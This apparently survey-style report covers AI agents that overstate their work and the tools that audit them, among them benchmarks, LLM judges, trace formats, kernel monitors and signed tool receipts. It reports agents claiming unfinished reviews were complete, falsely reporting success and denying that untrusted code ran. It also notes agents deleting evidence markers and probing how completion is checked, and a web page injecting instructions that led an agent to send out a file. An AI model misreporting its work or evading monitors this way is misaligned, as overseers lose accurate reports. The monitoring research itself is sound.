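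The agent's fault is that it did not disclose the selection, which would have taken one sentence. The objection is stronger against the omissions, since an agent might reasonably think that a one-page brief needs no list of unread files. But the agent had been asked in the prompts how it scoped the review. Even if the omission label is too harsh, explicit overclaims alone make up 52.8% of the incomplete runs.

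### Splitting the work among subagents

If agents skip files because a long review is tedious, dividing the work should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. They required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited subagents in the other half. A subagent is a further agent run that the first agent starts to do part of the task.

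| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, more reviews were complete, but the incomplete ones were more likely to mislead. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. That is fair for the incomplete reviews, but users don't know in advance whether a review will be complete. Across all runs, the study's counts imply that the share of misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

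The rise among incomplete reviews may come from how subagents report. The main agent often sees only their summaries, so if a summary overstates what the subagent did, the main agent may repeat the error. Smyth and colleagues could still count the files because they had collected the subagents' own records, which an operator may not have.

### How far the rates apply

Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore apply to long, demanding reviews and would probably be lower for short tasks.

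The judge was another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, which both count as misleading, so the 80.4% figure is stable. But repeating the judgments can't show whether human readers would agree with them, because the judge can make the same mistake each time.

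*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives a better idea of ordinary use. It compares each of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, with the record of the work that preceded it. 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 13.10% contained three or more. These rates aren't directly comparable with OverclaimBench's because they cover every kind of claim about the work, including small ones. The sessions also come from programmers who work in public and chose to share their logs.

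The researchers separately analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In the others, it had misreported what a check or action had shown, credited work to the wrong place or version, or given a faulty technical explanation. The agent had often done real work before making the false claim. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still unfulfilled.

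Sorting out such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, although the failing software may explain part of the difference. The cases include only errors that a user noticed, and unnoticed errors may be of different kinds.

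### False success, and judges that believe it

Operators with thousands of runs a day can't read every trace, so many use a language model to judge whether each run succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well these models detect *false success*, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment state shows otherwise. This differs from an overclaim, which is checked against the agent's actions, because an agent can report every action honestly and still be wrong about whether those actions achieved the result.

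Advani studied 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program inspects the final state of the system. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and false success accounted for 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and shop tasks. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. It tended to reason that the action must have worked, without checking the system.

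The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but Advani presents this only as a hypothesis, because the telecom tasks differ in other ways too and produced just 15 cases.

False success was even more common on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Agents reported "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a final status. These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success.

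Five language models then judged a sample of the tau2-bench runs under several sets of instructions. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best judge reached 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

The judges made errors because they treated confident language as evidence. They rated failed runs that ended with phrases like "successfully updated" as more complete than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. A simple program that learned from word patterns did better, with a score of 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

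The simple program is a cheap way to choose which runs a person should look at, but it can't verify anything. Half of the runs it flagged at that rate were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. In a small test, rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

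Advani's judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer leading models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The unfaithful-reports study built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that picks out each claim in a report and compares it with the trace, guided by the list of common errors. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers only asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71%. The instructions therefore made a large difference even with a strong model, and checking claim by claim looks more promising than asking for one overall verdict. The same team labelled the reports and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share some errors. The detector also checks reports only against the trace, so it can't discover that a payment that looks complete there never arrived.

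### Why agents overclaim

OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded confident reports the grader could not check. This explanation also fits overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues add that an easy task takes an agent about as little effort to do as to claim, but as tasks become longer, the work takes more effort and the claim does not.

Training could teach a model to claim that it completed unfinished work in two ways. In the first, the model sometimes leaves work unfinished during training and the grader rewards its claim of completion anyway. A report that admits a gap might even score lower, which would discourage disclosure. In the second, the training tasks are so short that the model always does what it reports. Training then never teaches it that the work matters as well as the report, and the problem appears only when users give it longer tasks. A grader that inspects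 the trace would remove the first cause. The second would also require training tasks long enough that models might skip some of the work.

No experiment has tested these explanations against each other, and Smyth and colleagues say that theirs did not examine the cause. Some of their results do suggest a general habit of claiming completeness. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which is hard to explain as losing track of a few files. The habit also seems to persist despite OpenAI's remedy of rewarding models for admitting that an impossible task can't be done. The GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI introduced that training, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. If they received that training, it did not lead them to admit that they had left a possible task unfinished.

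Advani's results show how training could create the habit. If the reward comes from a judge that takes confident endings as evidence of success, the agent will learn to write them. Penalising false claims could cause a different problem, because an agent could then avoid the penalty by reporting very little. The unfaithful-reports study suggests scoring the report separately from the work, and checking that an accurate report scores higher than an overstated or overcautious report of the same work.

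Some false claims of checking may have little to do with reward. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the given text. A trace would show that the model had read the file, but someone would have to compare the proof with the report to find the error.

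### What makes a self-check verifiable

A user can verify a reported self-check if the agent supplies the exact command, its raw output and the version of the work it tested, and someone else can rerun the command. The command shows what kind of check it was, and the raw output shows whether it passed. In the "All clean" case, the raw output would have revealed that the report was unsupported, because the line about 236 files did not show that they were free of errors. Both the command and the output should come from the harness's trace, not from the agent's message.

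Which version of the code was tested matters because agents often keep editing after a test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted a coding agent's claim of verification as supported only if a relevant check ran after the last change, on the code that the agent delivered. In two sets of 510 runs, 22 and 32 runs failed this standard. The counts are rough because the reviewer was an AI assistant that could see the overall results. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested how well coding agents build other agents, found six unsupported reports among its building tasks. In four of them, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version of that code had never run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, so such admissions seem to need less checking than claims of success.

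The same problem can arise during deployment. In one case from the unfaithful-reports study, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it was of the previous version, which was still running.

These details don't show that the check covered the requirement, so an accurate report also has to state what remains unchecked. For the plugin that hung, the study suggests reporting that it started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in program and that startup in the real program still had to be tested. Accurate facts don't guarantee an accurate conclusion, or the reverse. In one experiment in Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope.

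Rerunning a test catches an invented or outdated result, but still misses any fault the test doesn't cover. Catching those faults takes new tests written from the requirement. Sion and April tried this on three small services with 46 deliberately inserted faults. A second model run, started without the builder's conversation, wrote tests that caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement. The independent tests occasionally required the wrong behaviour, so when one fails, a person still has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

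When an agent claims to have reviewed a set of files, the harness can do most of the checking without another model. It already has every tool result, so it could print "41 of 100 files opened" beside the agent's summary. A line like that would have contradicted Claude Fable 5 in one security audit, where it claimed to have read the full source of the billing service but missed all four planted defects.

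## Traces and logs: what is recorded, and where

A line such as "41 of 100 files opened" is only as accurate as the record the harness computes it from. Software can record an agent's actions at several points, from the loop around the model down to the operating system, but at each point some actions go unrecorded.

### A trace as a tree of spans

Engineers usually store a trace as a set of *spans*. Each span covers one operation and has a start time, an end time, a status and some context, according to *A²E* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing agents. All the spans of a run share one trace identifier. Each span except the top one also identifies its parent, the larger operation it belongs to, so the spans form a tree.

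Here is the shop owner's invoice run in this form, with invented times and token counts (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which model providers charge):

| Step | Parent | Operation | Start | Duration | Status | Arguments and result | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agent run | 09:14:02 | 53 s | ok | Owner's request; final message | 9,650 / 1,060 |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | 09:14:02 | 3 s | ok | Conversation; request for `search_mail` | 1,850 / 40 |
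| 3 | 1 | `search_mail` | 09:14:05 | 2 s | ok | "invoice", since 1 October; three messages | |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | 09:14:07 | 24 s | ok | Conversation; request for `pay_invoice` | 2,040 / 620 |
| 5 | 1 | `pay_invoice` | 09:14:31 | 3 s | ok | Harlow Print, €420; "accepted", number 5531 | |
| 6 | 5 | Web request to the payment service | 09:14:31 | 3 s | ok | Payment order; "accepted" | |
| 7 | 1 | Model call | 09:14:34 | 14 s | ok | Conversation; request for `get_payment` | 2,690 / 350 |
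| 8 | 1 | `get_payment` | 09:14:48 | 1 s | ok | Number 5531; "completed" | |
| 9 | 1 | Model call | 09:14:49 | 6 s | ok | Conversation; final message | 3,070 / 50 |

Steps 3, 5 and 8 are the tool calls from the simpler trace. The other rows show that the model ran four times and how much text the operator paid for. The input grows with each model call because the harness resends the whole conversation.

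Step 6 shows why the parent column is useful. If the harness had sent the payment order twice, two web requests would list step 5 as their parent. The operator would learn of the duplicate only if something recorded web requests separately from tool calls.

Real traces are longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults in agent runs, reports tens to a few hundred spans per run, including 64 for one database assistant. Formats also differ in what they record. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares several and finds that SWE-smith records messages and tool calls but no times or token counts, while Mooncake does the reverse. An operator with only a Mooncake trace could work out what the invoice run cost, but not whether it made a payment.

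### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the spans and fields in an agent's trace, so that one viewer can display traces from different companies' agents. The names include `invoke_agent` for an agent run, `chat` for a conversational model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call.

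OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies which fields a tool call's span should have. The main ones would look like this for the payment:

| Field | Requirement | Value in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | `execute_tool` |
| Error type | Required if the call ended in an error | Absent |
| Tool name | Recommended | `pay_invoice` |
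| Call identifier | Recommended if available | The identifier of the model's request |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Harlow Print, €420 |
| Result | Opt-in | "accepted", number 5531 |

Because the arguments and the result are opt-in, a trace made with the default settings would show that `pay_invoice` ran for three seconds without an error, but not who received the money or how much. Someone reading the trace could tell if an agent never called the tool, but not if it paid the wrong supplier.

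OpenTelemetry's default of not recording content is reasonable, because prompts and tool results can contain private information and are expensive to store. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the span. Operators then have to keep both the span and the stored content for as long as anyone might need to check the run.

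The lack of an error type is also weak evidence that a tool worked. Most of the dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' experiments followed tool results that had the status "ok" but a useless value. A span for such a call would normally have no error type, and a reader could not tell the call from a successful one without the opt-in result field.

The conventions are still unfinished. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on tracking what agents cost, gives their overall status as "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the software company TrueFoundry's blog, that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August. Several versions are now in use. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, tools built on version 1.36 or earlier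 should keep their existing version as the default, so two operators who both follow the conventions may record different fields.

Someone also has to write the code that produces these spans for each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it.

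### AgentTrace's schema

OpenTelemetry's conventions mostly name operations and their fields. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a schema that also sorts events by the part of the agent's activity they describe. Every event has its own identifier, a trace identifier, a span identifier, a timestamp and one of three labels, which the researchers call surfaces:

- *Operational* events record calls to the agent program's functions, with a summary of the arguments and result, the duration and any error.
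- *Cognitive* events record prompts, the model's answers and any written reasoning or plans.
- *Contextual* events record exchanges with outside systems, such as web services, databases and files.

In the invoice run, the call to `pay_invoice` would be operational, the model's note that the Harlow invoice was due would be cognitive, and the web request to the payment service would be contextual.

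AgentTrace collects operational events by replacing each chosen function with a wrapper when the program starts. The wrapper writes a "start" event, runs the original function, and then writes either a "complete" or an "error" event. AgentTrace collects contextual events using OpenTelemetry software that modifies common programming libraries in a similar way. Developers therefore don't have to add logging to every function by hand.

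The schema makes it easy to compare what the model planned with what the program did, though the cognitive events are self-reports. The operational events keep only summaries of arguments and results, which may omit the amount or the payee. AlSayyad and colleagues designed the logger so that its failures never stop the agent. This suits an operator who wants a reliable service, but the agent can then act without being recorded. The paper claims low overhead but reports no measurements.

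### Where to record

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes logging built into the agent's software from logging that intercepts messages at its boundaries. The following table divides these into five points where someone could record the invoice run.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Function calls, written reasoning, web requests made through modified libraries | Functions without a wrapper; separate programs that the agent starts |
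| Harness | Each request the model wrote, whether the harness executed it, and the result the model received | Anything a tool did beyond the text it returned |
| Proxy between agent and tool | Every message that passes through it, including repeated ones | Local tools and connections that bypass it; the reason for a request |
| Operating system kernel | Programs started, files opened and network connections made on that computer | The purpose of an action; anything on another computer |
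| Receiving service | Requests that arrived and what they changed | Actions elsewhere; usually, which agent run sent the request |

The harness is the best place to catch fabricated tool use because it handles both the model's request and the tool's execution. A log of only the model's output would not have exposed most of the fabrications that Gurram traced.

The same problem can arise with a proxy between the agent and the *model*, such as Cloudflare's AI Gateway. According to Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the gateway exports the prompts, the model's answers, token counts and an estimated cost. Its record of the invoice run would include the model's request to pay Harlow Print whether or not the harness acted on it. A proxy between the harness and the payment service would have one entry for each time the harness sent the order, and none if it never did.

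The payment service's log is the best evidence of which orders reached it. The operator still has to match each order to a run, which is easy for one payment and hard for thousands of similar ones. The harness can help by sending its trace identifier with each request, and W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header for this purpose. This works only if the service stores the identifier, which an outside company may have no reason to do.

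### Joining messages to system events with eBPF

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs go through it to open files, start other programs and use the network, so a monitor in the kernel can record these actions even if the agent's own software doesn't log them. But kernel records lack context. An entry might show that a process opened `invoices.csv` and contacted a server, but not whether the user had asked for that.

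*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to supply the context. It uses eBPF, which lets small monitoring programs run inside the kernel after the kernel has checked them for safety. The tool collects one stream of messages between the agent and the model, read on the agent's computer just before encryption or just after decryption, and another of system events, such as new processes, opened files and network connections.

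AgentSight then uses three clues to decide which message led to which event:

- *Process lineage*: the agent's process started the process that acted, directly or through a chain of other processes.
- *Timing*: the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's answer.
- *Matching arguments*: the answer contains the same file name, web address or command as the event.

If the model writes a command to run `report.py` and a process descended from the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, the file name, process ancestry and timing all link the two events. A second language model then checks the joined record for suspicious behaviour.

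AgentSight slowed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by an average of 2.9% on three programming tasks. In a separate case study, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. The case shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report no rates of missed attacks or false alarms.

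### Why delayed actions are hard to attribute

AgentSight's clues work best when an action soon follows the message that caused it. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script that sends payment reminders, schedules it to run every hour, and exits. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the script. The lineage clue fails because the agent's process did not start the scheduler, and an hour is far outside the timing window. The script's name may still match the old conversation, but a matching name doesn't prove it is the same file.

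*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling everything the agent affects. When the tool recognises a new prompt to the model, a program in the kernel assigns the prompt a number, which then spreads by fixed rules. A process passes the number to any process it starts and any file it writes, and a process that later opens or runs the file receives it too. Network connections can also carry the number.

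The reminder script would therefore keep its label after the agent had exited. When the scheduler opened the script, the label would pass to the scheduler's process and then to whatever the script did next. Each independent prompt gets a new number linked to the old one, which keeps separate tasks from merging into one chain.

In one of Bao and colleagues' tests of AgentLoupe, an agent wrote and scheduled a script that later opened a network connection. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the conversation in which the agent wrote the script. In another test, an agent left an instruction in a file and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

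AgentLoupe's labels slow the agent down more than AgentSight's matching does. Over three programming tasks, AgentLoupe increased completion time by 4.5% to just under 8%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Both increases are small compared with the normal variation in how long an agent takes.

The accuracy of the labels is much less certain. If a labelled process writes to a file that many programs read, the label can spread to activity that has little to do with the agent. Bao and colleagues call this risk "dependency explosion" and have not measured how often the tool adds a wrong link or misses a real one. They also argue that AgentSight would fail in their two cases, but they base this on its design and leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

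The labels also exist only on the computer that runs AgentLoupe. If the agent had used the payment service on 8 October to schedule a payment to Brandt Supplies for 5 November, the transfer would run on the payment company's machines, so the operator would have to use the payment number to connect it to the October run.

### What makes a log complete

A log is *complete* for a kind of action if every action of that kind during the run left an entry detailed enough to identify it. A log can be complete for tool calls but not for file changes, so a claim of completeness has to specify the kind of action. Completeness matters most for claims that something did *not* happen, because a missing entry is evidence only if the log would have contained every such action.

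A single shell command can do many things. A harness may record one call with the argument `bash cleanup.sh` and the result "done", while the script deletes 200 files and contacts a server. The log includes every tool call but almost no information about the files. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason to monitor the kernel, where the deletions and the connection can each produce an event.

Subagents may keep their own logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write a separate log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. The logs could be joined directly if the agents passed the trace identifier to one another. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each handoff as a pair of spans, one for sending and one for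 receiving. A sending span with no matching receiving span may mean that part of the record is missing. Without a shared identifier or paired spans, the main agent's trace might contain only the subagent's summary.

Some tools run on the model provider's servers, where the operator can't install a monitor. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its API and managed agents, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). The operator can then keep the provider's records alongside its own, but it still has to trust that the provider's are accurate.

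Logs may also cut off long outputs. OpenTelemetry lets tools shorten message contents, and AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted message. AgentLoupe marks incomplete captures; without that mark, a reader could mistake a shortened output for a short one. It also matters whether the harness shortened the text before or after the model received it. In a file review like those in OverclaimBench, an agent's claim to have read the missing text would be false if the harness cut it before the model received it. If the text was cut only from the log, the model may have received it, and the trace could make an honest agent appear to have skipped it.

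Operators with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their traces, so a missing trace does not show that the run never took place.

### Reconstructing a decision from vendors' records

Even a complete list of actions may not show why an agent took them or who allowed it to. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined how much of a decision an investigator could recover from the records of six widely used agent kits and formats, by running the same program on a sample record from each and scoring seven items.

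| Item | Amazon Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic Claude | OpenAI Agents | OpenTelemetry (Google Vertex) | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Policy that applied | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Identity of the operator | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| What the agent was authorised to do | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Model's reasoning | no | no | no | no | no | no |
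| Action taken | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State afterwards | yes | no | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The action could be recovered from all six records, but the model's reasoning could not be recovered from any of them. Whether the other five items could be recovered varied by record. For the invoice payment, a record like the lowest-scoring ones would contain the call to `pay_invoice` but might not show whether a rule permitted the agent to pay €420 without asking, or what the account looked like afterwards.

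The scores are not a sound basis for ranking the vendors. Each column comes from a single example, written by hand with placeholder data to demonstrate the program, not from a real run. A different example from the same vendor might have included the missing items. Solozobov also wrote the program and the list of seven items, and nobody else checked the classifications. He describes the work as a pilot and plans a larger study with 20 to 50 real traces per vendor. The low OpenTelemetry score is, however, consistent with the OpenTelemetry conventions, which define no policy or permission fields for tool calls.

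### Final reports compared with an independent file history

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports against a record the agents did not write. They gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder that also contained untrusted code, which the agent could trigger during ordinary work. The code only wrote a marker file, but in a real attack it could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

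The researchers kept two records of each of the 90 trials. One was a log of the agent's text, commands and outputs. For the other, a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file created, changed, renamed or deleted in the relevant folders. The researchers counted the code as having run only if both records supported it.

The untrusted code ran in 62 trials. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned a security issue, and three of those denied that the code had run, although the independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. A user who read "the file was never executed" would have had less reason to investigate than one who read nothing about the file.

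Some of the agents that didn't report the issue probably didn't know that anything had happened. In 16 of the 62 trials, the agent's recorded text contained no sign that it was aware of a risk. In the other 46, the text showed awareness at some point in the run. Only 13 reports mentioned the issue, so in at least 33 trials the agent had written about a risk but left it out of its report. An overseer with the trace could have found those remarks, but they would not have shown whether the code ran, because agents sometimes recognised the danger and avoided it.

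The final state of the folder was not reliable either. The marker file showed that the code had run, but by the end of the trial agents had deleted it in six cases and overwritten it in four. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent saved its own report at the marker's location. The file history preserved the deleted and overwritten markers, and the command log showed where the misleading file came from, so the two records were more reliable together than either was alone.

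Each model had only six trials, all in one simple harness on computers without network access, and some agents suspected they were being tested, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The finding about evidence depends less on these details, since any agent with permission to change files can remove traces of what it did, even if it is only tidying up.

The monitor also needs protection. The behaviours that Yang and colleagues recorded include reading a file-system watcher's code and startup scripts "to understand how completion is verified". Signing each log entry would help expose tampering.

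## Signed receipts and other proofs that a tool ran

A *receipt* is a signed log entry for one tool call. It records that some program executed the call with given inputs and received a given output. If an agent reports a call that has no receipt, or a result that differs from the receipt, its report is unsupported or wrong.

### Hashes, keys and chains

A *hash function* turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of `hello` starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of the same word in quotation marks starts with 5aa762ae. Anyone who has the original text can check it against a stored hash, but recovering the text from the hash alone requires guessing it.

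A hash doesn't show who made a record, because anyone can change the text and compute a new hash. An *HMAC* (hash-based message authentication code) mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can produce a valid code. A checker recomputes the code with the same key and compares the two, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one.

A *public-key signature* uses two keys. The signer creates signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. Ed25519 is a common signature scheme that works this way.

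Signatures can reveal changes to individual records, but not the deletion of a whole record. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the link from the next one. Someone can still delete the latest entries unnoticed unless another person has kept a copy of the last hash. A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of many entries in pairs until a single hash remains, which allows a short proof that the log contains a particular entry.

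### A receipt for the mailbox search

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a harness that creates a receipt for every tool call it executes. For the shop owner's mailbox search, the receipt would look like this, with an invented identifier and codes:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7c1e… | Lets the agent's report refer to this call |
| Tool name | `search_mail` | Shows which tool ran |
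| Input hash | Hash of "invoice", since 1 October | Confirms the search terms to anyone who has them |
| Output hash | Hash of the three messages | Confirms the full result to anyone who has it |
| Result count | 3 | Checks claims about how many messages the search found |
| Facts | Harlow Print, €420, due 8 October, and so on | Checks names, amounts and dates |
| Time | 8 October, 09:14:05 | Places the call in the run |
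| Duration | 2 seconds | Helps to find slow or failed calls |
| Signature | HMAC made with the harness's key | Exposes changes to the fields that it covers |

The harness runs the search, stores the receipt and gives the model the search results with the receipt's identifier. The model never receives the key. The model is prompted to tag each factual claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it and the type of claim, such as a direct tool output or an inference. Basu adapted the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies sources of knowledge. A program then compares the tagged claims with the stored receipts.

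If the agent reports that it checked the payment without having called `get_payment`, the checking program finds no receipt for that call, and the model can't create a valid one without the key. If the agent reports five invoices but the receipt's count field is 3, the program detects the mismatch. If the agent reports that it found nothing, the program requires a receipt with a count of zero.

An ordinary harness trace would support the same three comparisons. The signature is useful when the record passes through a place where someone could change it, such as a shared disk, another company's server or the model's own output.

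### How many inserted errors NabaOS caught

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each consisted of a request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's answer. In 1,200 of them, Basu had inserted an error into a correct answer, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The answer cites a call that does not exist | 94.2% |
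| False absence | "No results found" after a search that returned some | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | A changed sender or price | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Five emails when the tool returned three | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | "Alice is worried about the deadline" | 82.3% |
| Invented source | A link to a page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS also raised false alarms on 4% of the 600 unedited answers. It added about 12 milliseconds per response, and always less than 15. A small classifier that looked only at features of the answer caught 68% of the errors, and asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught 45%.

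The overall detection rate is uncertain. Basu reports 91%, but the six types are equally common, so the overall rate should match the average of their rates, which is 87.2%. The rates by language average 90.8%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also describes the check for invented calls as deterministic. Looking up an identifier that doesn't exist should fail every time, yet NabaOS missed 5.8% of these cases, and the paper doesn't explain why.

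Edited answers are also easier to check than real ones. Basu inserted an invented call by adding a false identifier for the program to look up. In practice, a model that invents a call may write "I checked the payment" and cite nothing. NabaOS treats an answer without tags as unsupported, which would catch that sentence but also flag true answers from models that ignore the tagging instruction. In Basu's experiments, Claude models followed the instruction about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The 12-millisecond figure also doesn't appear to include the time the model spends writing the tags.

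### Gaps in the NabaOS design

The paper says that the signature covers the receipt's fields and that changing the result count would invalidate it, but in its formula the HMAC covers only the identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash and time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count from 3 to 0, or the amount from €420 to €240, without invalidating the signature. The model can't edit the stored receipts, so this wouldn't affect the test results, but it would matter in a dispute between the shop owner and the company that runs the agent.

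Including every field in the signature would fix the problem, and the released software may already do this. Even if the software uses the printed formula, anyone who kept the original search results could check them against the output hash and recount the messages.

The choice of HMAC is harder to work around because the same secret key creates and checks a receipt. If the bookkeeping company gives the shop owner its key so she can check receipts, she could also forge them, so neither side could use a receipt to convince a third party.

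ZeroClaw's *Tool Receipts*, which documents an agent runtime whose receipts are based on Basu's paper, openly accepts this limit. ZeroClaw creates a new key each time it starts and keeps it only in memory. This makes the key hard to steal, but nobody can verify earlier receipts after a restart. The HMAC covers the tool's name, full arguments, full result and time, so it avoids the omission in Basu's formula.

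ZeroClaw can also print receipts under the agent's answer. In the documentation's example, the answer gives the weather in Istanbul as 16°C, and a long code labelled "weather" appears below it. The code would be the same if the model had misreported the tool's result as 26°C. It shows the user that a weather call took place, but only a program with the key and the recorded result could detect the error.

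Basu also claims that the receipts are complete, because the harness creates exactly one for each tool call. This holds only for calls that pass through the harness, and a script that sends ten emails gets a single receipt. When the harness doesn't control an agent's internal tool calls, NabaOS has no receipts for them, so it reopens the cited web pages, repeats calculations and checks dates, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. ZeroClaw has a similar gap because it prints the list of receipts before subagents running in the background have finished.

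The NabaOS receipt has no hash of the previous receipt either. Someone who could delete files could remove the receipt for an embarrassing call, and the remaining signatures would all still be valid.

### Signing outside the agent's process

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) addresses several of these problems by moving the key into a separate program, a proxy between the harness and each MCP tool server. The proxy forwards every request, observes the response and signs a receipt with an Ed25519 private key that the agent's process doesn't have. The receipts go into a log that combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree, and anyone with the public key can check them.

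Each Epistemic Guard receipt also records the call's outcome, which would help with the failures that agents tend to misreport. The proxy distinguishes four outcomes: the tool succeeded, the tool ran and returned an error, the server rejected the request before running the tool, or the server crashed partway through. In Maxwell's tests, the proxy classified all 40 deliberately varied calls correctly, and the log checker rejected all 200 altered receipts.

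Maxwell's system uses a small language model to find sentences that claim a completed action, such as "I sent the email," so it doesn't depend on the agent tagging its own claims. It then searches for a valid receipt from the same turn that shows a successful call of the right kind. If the sentence names a file or an address, the receipt's arguments must contain it.

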